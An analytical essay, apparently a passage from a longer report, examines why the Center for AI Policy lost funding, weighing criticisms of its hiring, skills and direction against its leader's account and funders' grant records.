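Green-Lowe thought funders had misjudged a capable team. Four months after Green-Lowe's appeal, Williams published a post-mortem in which he partly agreed with the funders. When he started writing it, he believed that funders opposed advocacy in general. But several people who knew the funding world told him that CAIP's trouble raising money came mainly from its own shortcomings, and he concluded that its mistakes had mattered more than he had thought. He added that several other advocacy groups had started without any public sign of money trouble.

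### The criticism

Multiple people told Williams that CAIP's biggest mistake was probably hiring too quickly. According to Williams, some employees did not suit their jobs as a result, and the team lacked important skills, including technical expertise. He said that CAIP's later restructuring helped in some ways but still left some people in jobs that did not match their backgrounds. He also said that CAIP lacked a clear direction and that its staff developed different ideas about how to pursue its mission. Williams thought this weakened CAIP's advocacy and contributed to the early departure of two founders. He would not have blamed a funder for counting those departures against CAIP.

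Much of this is second-hand. Williams named neither his informants nor the employees, and he did not say when the restructuring happened or how many people were in the wrong jobs. Some informants may have worked for funders, who would prefer an explanation that faulted CAIP. Williams had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failings, since he wanted someone to found a successor. He also blamed funders for favouring research and for expecting advocacy groups to have near-superstar leaders, and he estimated that direct advocacy received under 3% of AI safety money. Nobody he consulted argued that CAIP had done more harm than good.

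He did quote one former team member, also unnamed, who had left partly because they "were not excited about our team". The person had also become less hopeful about passing major legislation and felt unsuited to advocacy. Green-Lowe gave reasons similar to those two for Larsen's exit, but mentioned no dissatisfaction with colleagues. The short remark about the team could refer to its members' skills, their plans or how well they worked together.

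### Did CAIP hire too fast?

CAIP expanded twice, and the criticism fits the first expansion better. Larsen was still executive director when CAIP made its first few professional hires. A mistake then would have involved only two or three people, but one unsuitable person in a team of five is a serious problem. The second expansion roughly doubled the staff between mid-2024 and January 2025. Williams was not sure that slower growth would have been the obvious choice then, because it was hard to predict that eager donors would become reluctant within a year.

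Green-Lowe wrote that in 2024 he hired people as fast as he could find suitable ones. His 80 hours of searching per recruit make it hard to call the process careless, but they don't show how well the new employees fitted their jobs. The one hour he needed to raise the money for a year's pay is less reassuring. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, so nobody outside CAIP was making it slow down or justify each new post.

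In a separate forum discussion about recruitment, Green-Lowe argued that small, new organisations often can't justify spending dozens of hours on a better hiring process, because they make too few hires to learn from and may not last long enough to benefit. This makes economic sense, but poor matches are likely under those conditions.

When CAIP offered lower salaries, weak candidates applied, which shows that good people were scarce at that pay. Green-Lowe did not say whether CAIP hired any of them. If it hired none, the episode supports his case for paying more and has little to do with employees who were in the wrong jobs.

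CAIP grew fast for an organisation with so little money in hand. In late 2024 it warned that its funds might last only through March 2025, yet it reached full size in January 2025. Green-Lowe's best reply is that CAIP took about nineteen months to reach ten people, which is not especially fast. He also denied that CAIP had planned badly, saying that the team's size had looked modest given the money that seemed to be available in 2024.

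A smaller team would have kept CAIP open longer. If it had employed five people from January 2025 at half the cost, it would have saved about $330,000 by the end of May, enough to pay the same five people until the end of October. Green-Lowe expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund to have paid out any grant by then. He would answer that five people could not lobby Congress properly, and he may be right, but CAIP would still have been open when any grant arrived. His evidence is therefore much stronger against the charge of careless hiring than against the charge that CAIP grew too fast.

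### Missing skills and unclear direction

The reported lack of technical expertise is puzzling, because CAIP's founders were technically minded and it later employed Joe Kwon. The complaint may concern the months in between. CAIP made its first professional hires to gain Washington experience, and Larsen, its former alignment researcher, left soon afterwards. If so, the departures caused at least part of the shortage.

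Open Philanthropy, a foundation that by Green-Lowe's account gives more than $100 million a year for AI governance alone, had almost the opposite concern. In the email turning CAIP down, which Green-Lowe published in June 2025, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy and its traction with policymakers but still had doubts about its "political aptitudes". It considered the lobbying record better than it had first thought, but not strong enough. CAIP had two lobbyists with long Washington careers by then, so the doubts probably concerned results, strategy or leadership more than a lack of experience. Williams's informants and Open Philanthropy both thought CAIP lacked some of the skills it needed, but they named different ones.

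Williams's point about competing visions is hard to test without details. CAIP did promote both its model bill and a yearly plan of more modest measures, but many lobbying groups do this.

In April 2025, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on AI risk, complained that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that deceives people and wipes out humanity. He worried that CAIP would give up honesty for influence. Green-Lowe pointed him to three recent articles in which CAIP had openly stated its fear of extinction. According to Green-Lowe, the manager did not respond directly to them.

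Green-Lowe placed some of the responsibility for CAIP's direction on its donors. He wrote that when he began hiring, he did not know how many meetings, press mentions or edits to bills they expected for their money. With clear targets, he might have changed CAIP's work or turned the job down. Donors could reasonably have told him more, but an organisation's leaders and board have to set its goals themselves. In making this complaint, Green-Lowe partly conceded that CAIP grew without an agreed measure of success.

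### What Larsen's exit told funders

A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal guessed that CAIP's money troubles had something to do with Larsen's departure. Larsen was well connected in AI safety, and the commenter suspected that funding had come easily because donors knew and trusted him. He did know grantmakers, having co-written the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covers $13 million in recommended grants. But that fund rejected CAIP's application with a form letter in March 2024, around the time he left.

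Green-Lowe first called Larsen's departure a "possible factor". He accepted that it counted against CAIP but thought institutional donors should not treat it as decisive. In a later comment, he described funders' overreaction to it as one of the most important parts of the story. He cited no funder who had told him so, and none of the rejections he published mentions Larsen. This isn't conclusive, because funders would rarely put doubts about a departed founder in a polite refusal.

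Another commenter, whom Green-Lowe addressed as Neel, did not claim to know much about CAIP. He argued more generally that when every major funder has passed on a well-known organisation, there is usually a reason, and an outside donor should hesitate before stepping in. He said funders tend to know more than the public and have strong incentives to keep criticism private. If they had liked CAIP but found lobbying too awkward to support, he would have expected them to recommend it quietly to donors with fewer constraints.

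This argument is strongest if the funders were well informed and judged CAIP independently. Green-Lowe named eight parties that he had approached without success, but some of them had hardly considered the matter:

- Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, was on the list. Someone replying on its behalf wrote that it had not previously spoken with CAIP and was generally happy to pass grants on to it.
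- The Long-Term Future Fund was also on it. Green-Lowe's March 2025 email to the fund's manager had gone into a spam folder, and another of its staff told him that he knew too little about CAIP to have a strong view.

Some of the other opinions may have come from the same few people. Green-Lowe wrote that some funders had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money. A recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund described himself to Green-Lowe as "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". If several funders relied on the same people in Washington, their refusals are weaker evidence about CAIP than independent judgments would be.

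Still, Open Philanthropy had collected information from CAIP for months before it refused. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's grant managers, whom Green-Lowe did not name, had worked at CAIP until February 2024. Green-Lowe repeatedly asked him for feedback and learned only that he found political advocacy unpromising in general and CAIP's results disappointing. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, also investigated CAIP and told it that its work was good but that Longview's donors had more promising options. Neel's argument therefore holds in a weaker form, since a few informed funders compared CAIP with the alternatives and preferred them.

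Green-Lowe's claim that nobody gave him a specific criticism also needs some qualification. Open Philanthropy told him it doubted CAIP's political skill and lobbying record, but it gave no example, so he had little to correct or dispute.

### The timing of the fall in funding

Larsen left in spring 2024. By Green-Lowe's account, CAIP still had a good reputation among donors that year, and its funding fell by more than half in 2025. CAIP found enough money to double its staff after Larsen left, whereas funding should have begun to fall in 2024 if donors had been backing him personally. Donors may have reacted late, because many decide once a year, and someone who gave in January 2024 might not have reconsidered until 2025. Knowing which months the six-figure cheques arrived would help show whether this happened, but Green-Lowe did not say.

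The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants shows $288,000 for CAIP in 2024 and nothing in 2023, when Larsen was in charge, or in 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for most of the fund's grants, also sponsored the organisation that passed on CAIP's seed money, so he may have been supporting CAIP from the start. The list doesn't give the month of the 2024 grant, but it shows that a large donor backed CAIP in the year its founder left. The grant would have covered about two months of the 2025 budget.

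The lack of a 2025 grant is harder to interpret. CAIP laid off its team months before it expected that money, so the fund may have passed over CAIP because it was already closing. However, the fund continued to support similar groups.

| Group | Grants listed for 2024 | Grants listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | None |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $2,621,000 | $772,000 |
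| AI Policy Institute | $442,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| Secure AI Project | None | $383,000 |
| Total | $3,401,000 | $3,306,000 |

The 2024 column includes grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund made outside its main round. The fund's total support for these five groups hardly changed, so a general retreat from advocacy probably doesn't explain its decisions. But the money moved between groups, and one recommender told Green-Lowe that there had been more excellent US policy organisations than the fund could support.

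Other funders were more reluctant. Open Philanthropy said it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups because of their tax treatment and political sensitivity. Williams found no sign that the Long-Term Future Fund had ever supported one. This long-standing reluctance explains why such funders never backed CAIP, but not why its funding fell suddenly, which would require people who gave in 2024 to stop giving. Green-Lowe reported that some funders no longer saw politics as an effective way to promote AI safety, and that change of mind would fit the timing.

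Hostile press doesn't explain CAIP's loss of funding well. A government relations professional suggested that articles linking AI safety groups to their funders, in Politico for example, had made large donors nervous. But Green-Lowe and Williams both thought the coverage had been worst when CAIP started and had improved since. If press were the cause, donors would have had to give generously soon after the worst coverage, then become nervous once it had eased.

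Competition for funding is a better explanation. Open Philanthropy told CAIP that the field had improved and now had several organisations doing great work, with too few donors to fund them all. CAIP could have lost funding without getting any worse, although doubts about its political skill would have made it easier for donors to drop.

### Where the two accounts really differ

Williams and Green-Lowe agree that founders left early, that CAIP took a long time to assemble a full team and that funders undervalue advocacy. They disagree about whether the team still had serious mismatches in 2025. CAIP's job descriptions from before and after the restructuring, together with its performance reviews, would show who had moved and whether the change had worked. The internal documents that Williams assembled may include some of these records.

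The dispute over CAIP's growth depends on what its leaders knew when they approved each new position. Board minutes and cash forecasts from the second half of 2024 would show whether donors had promised to renew their support or CAIP had assumed they would.

The most useful record on Larsen would be a dated list of CAIP's donors. Green-Lowe named institutions that refused him in 2025, but not the people who wrote large cheques in 2024 and then stopped. The commenter's suspicion would look much stronger if most of those people first gave while Larsen was in charge, but it would be hard to defend if they first gave to Green-Lowe after the spring of 2024. The funders' own notes would then be needed to establish what changed their minds.
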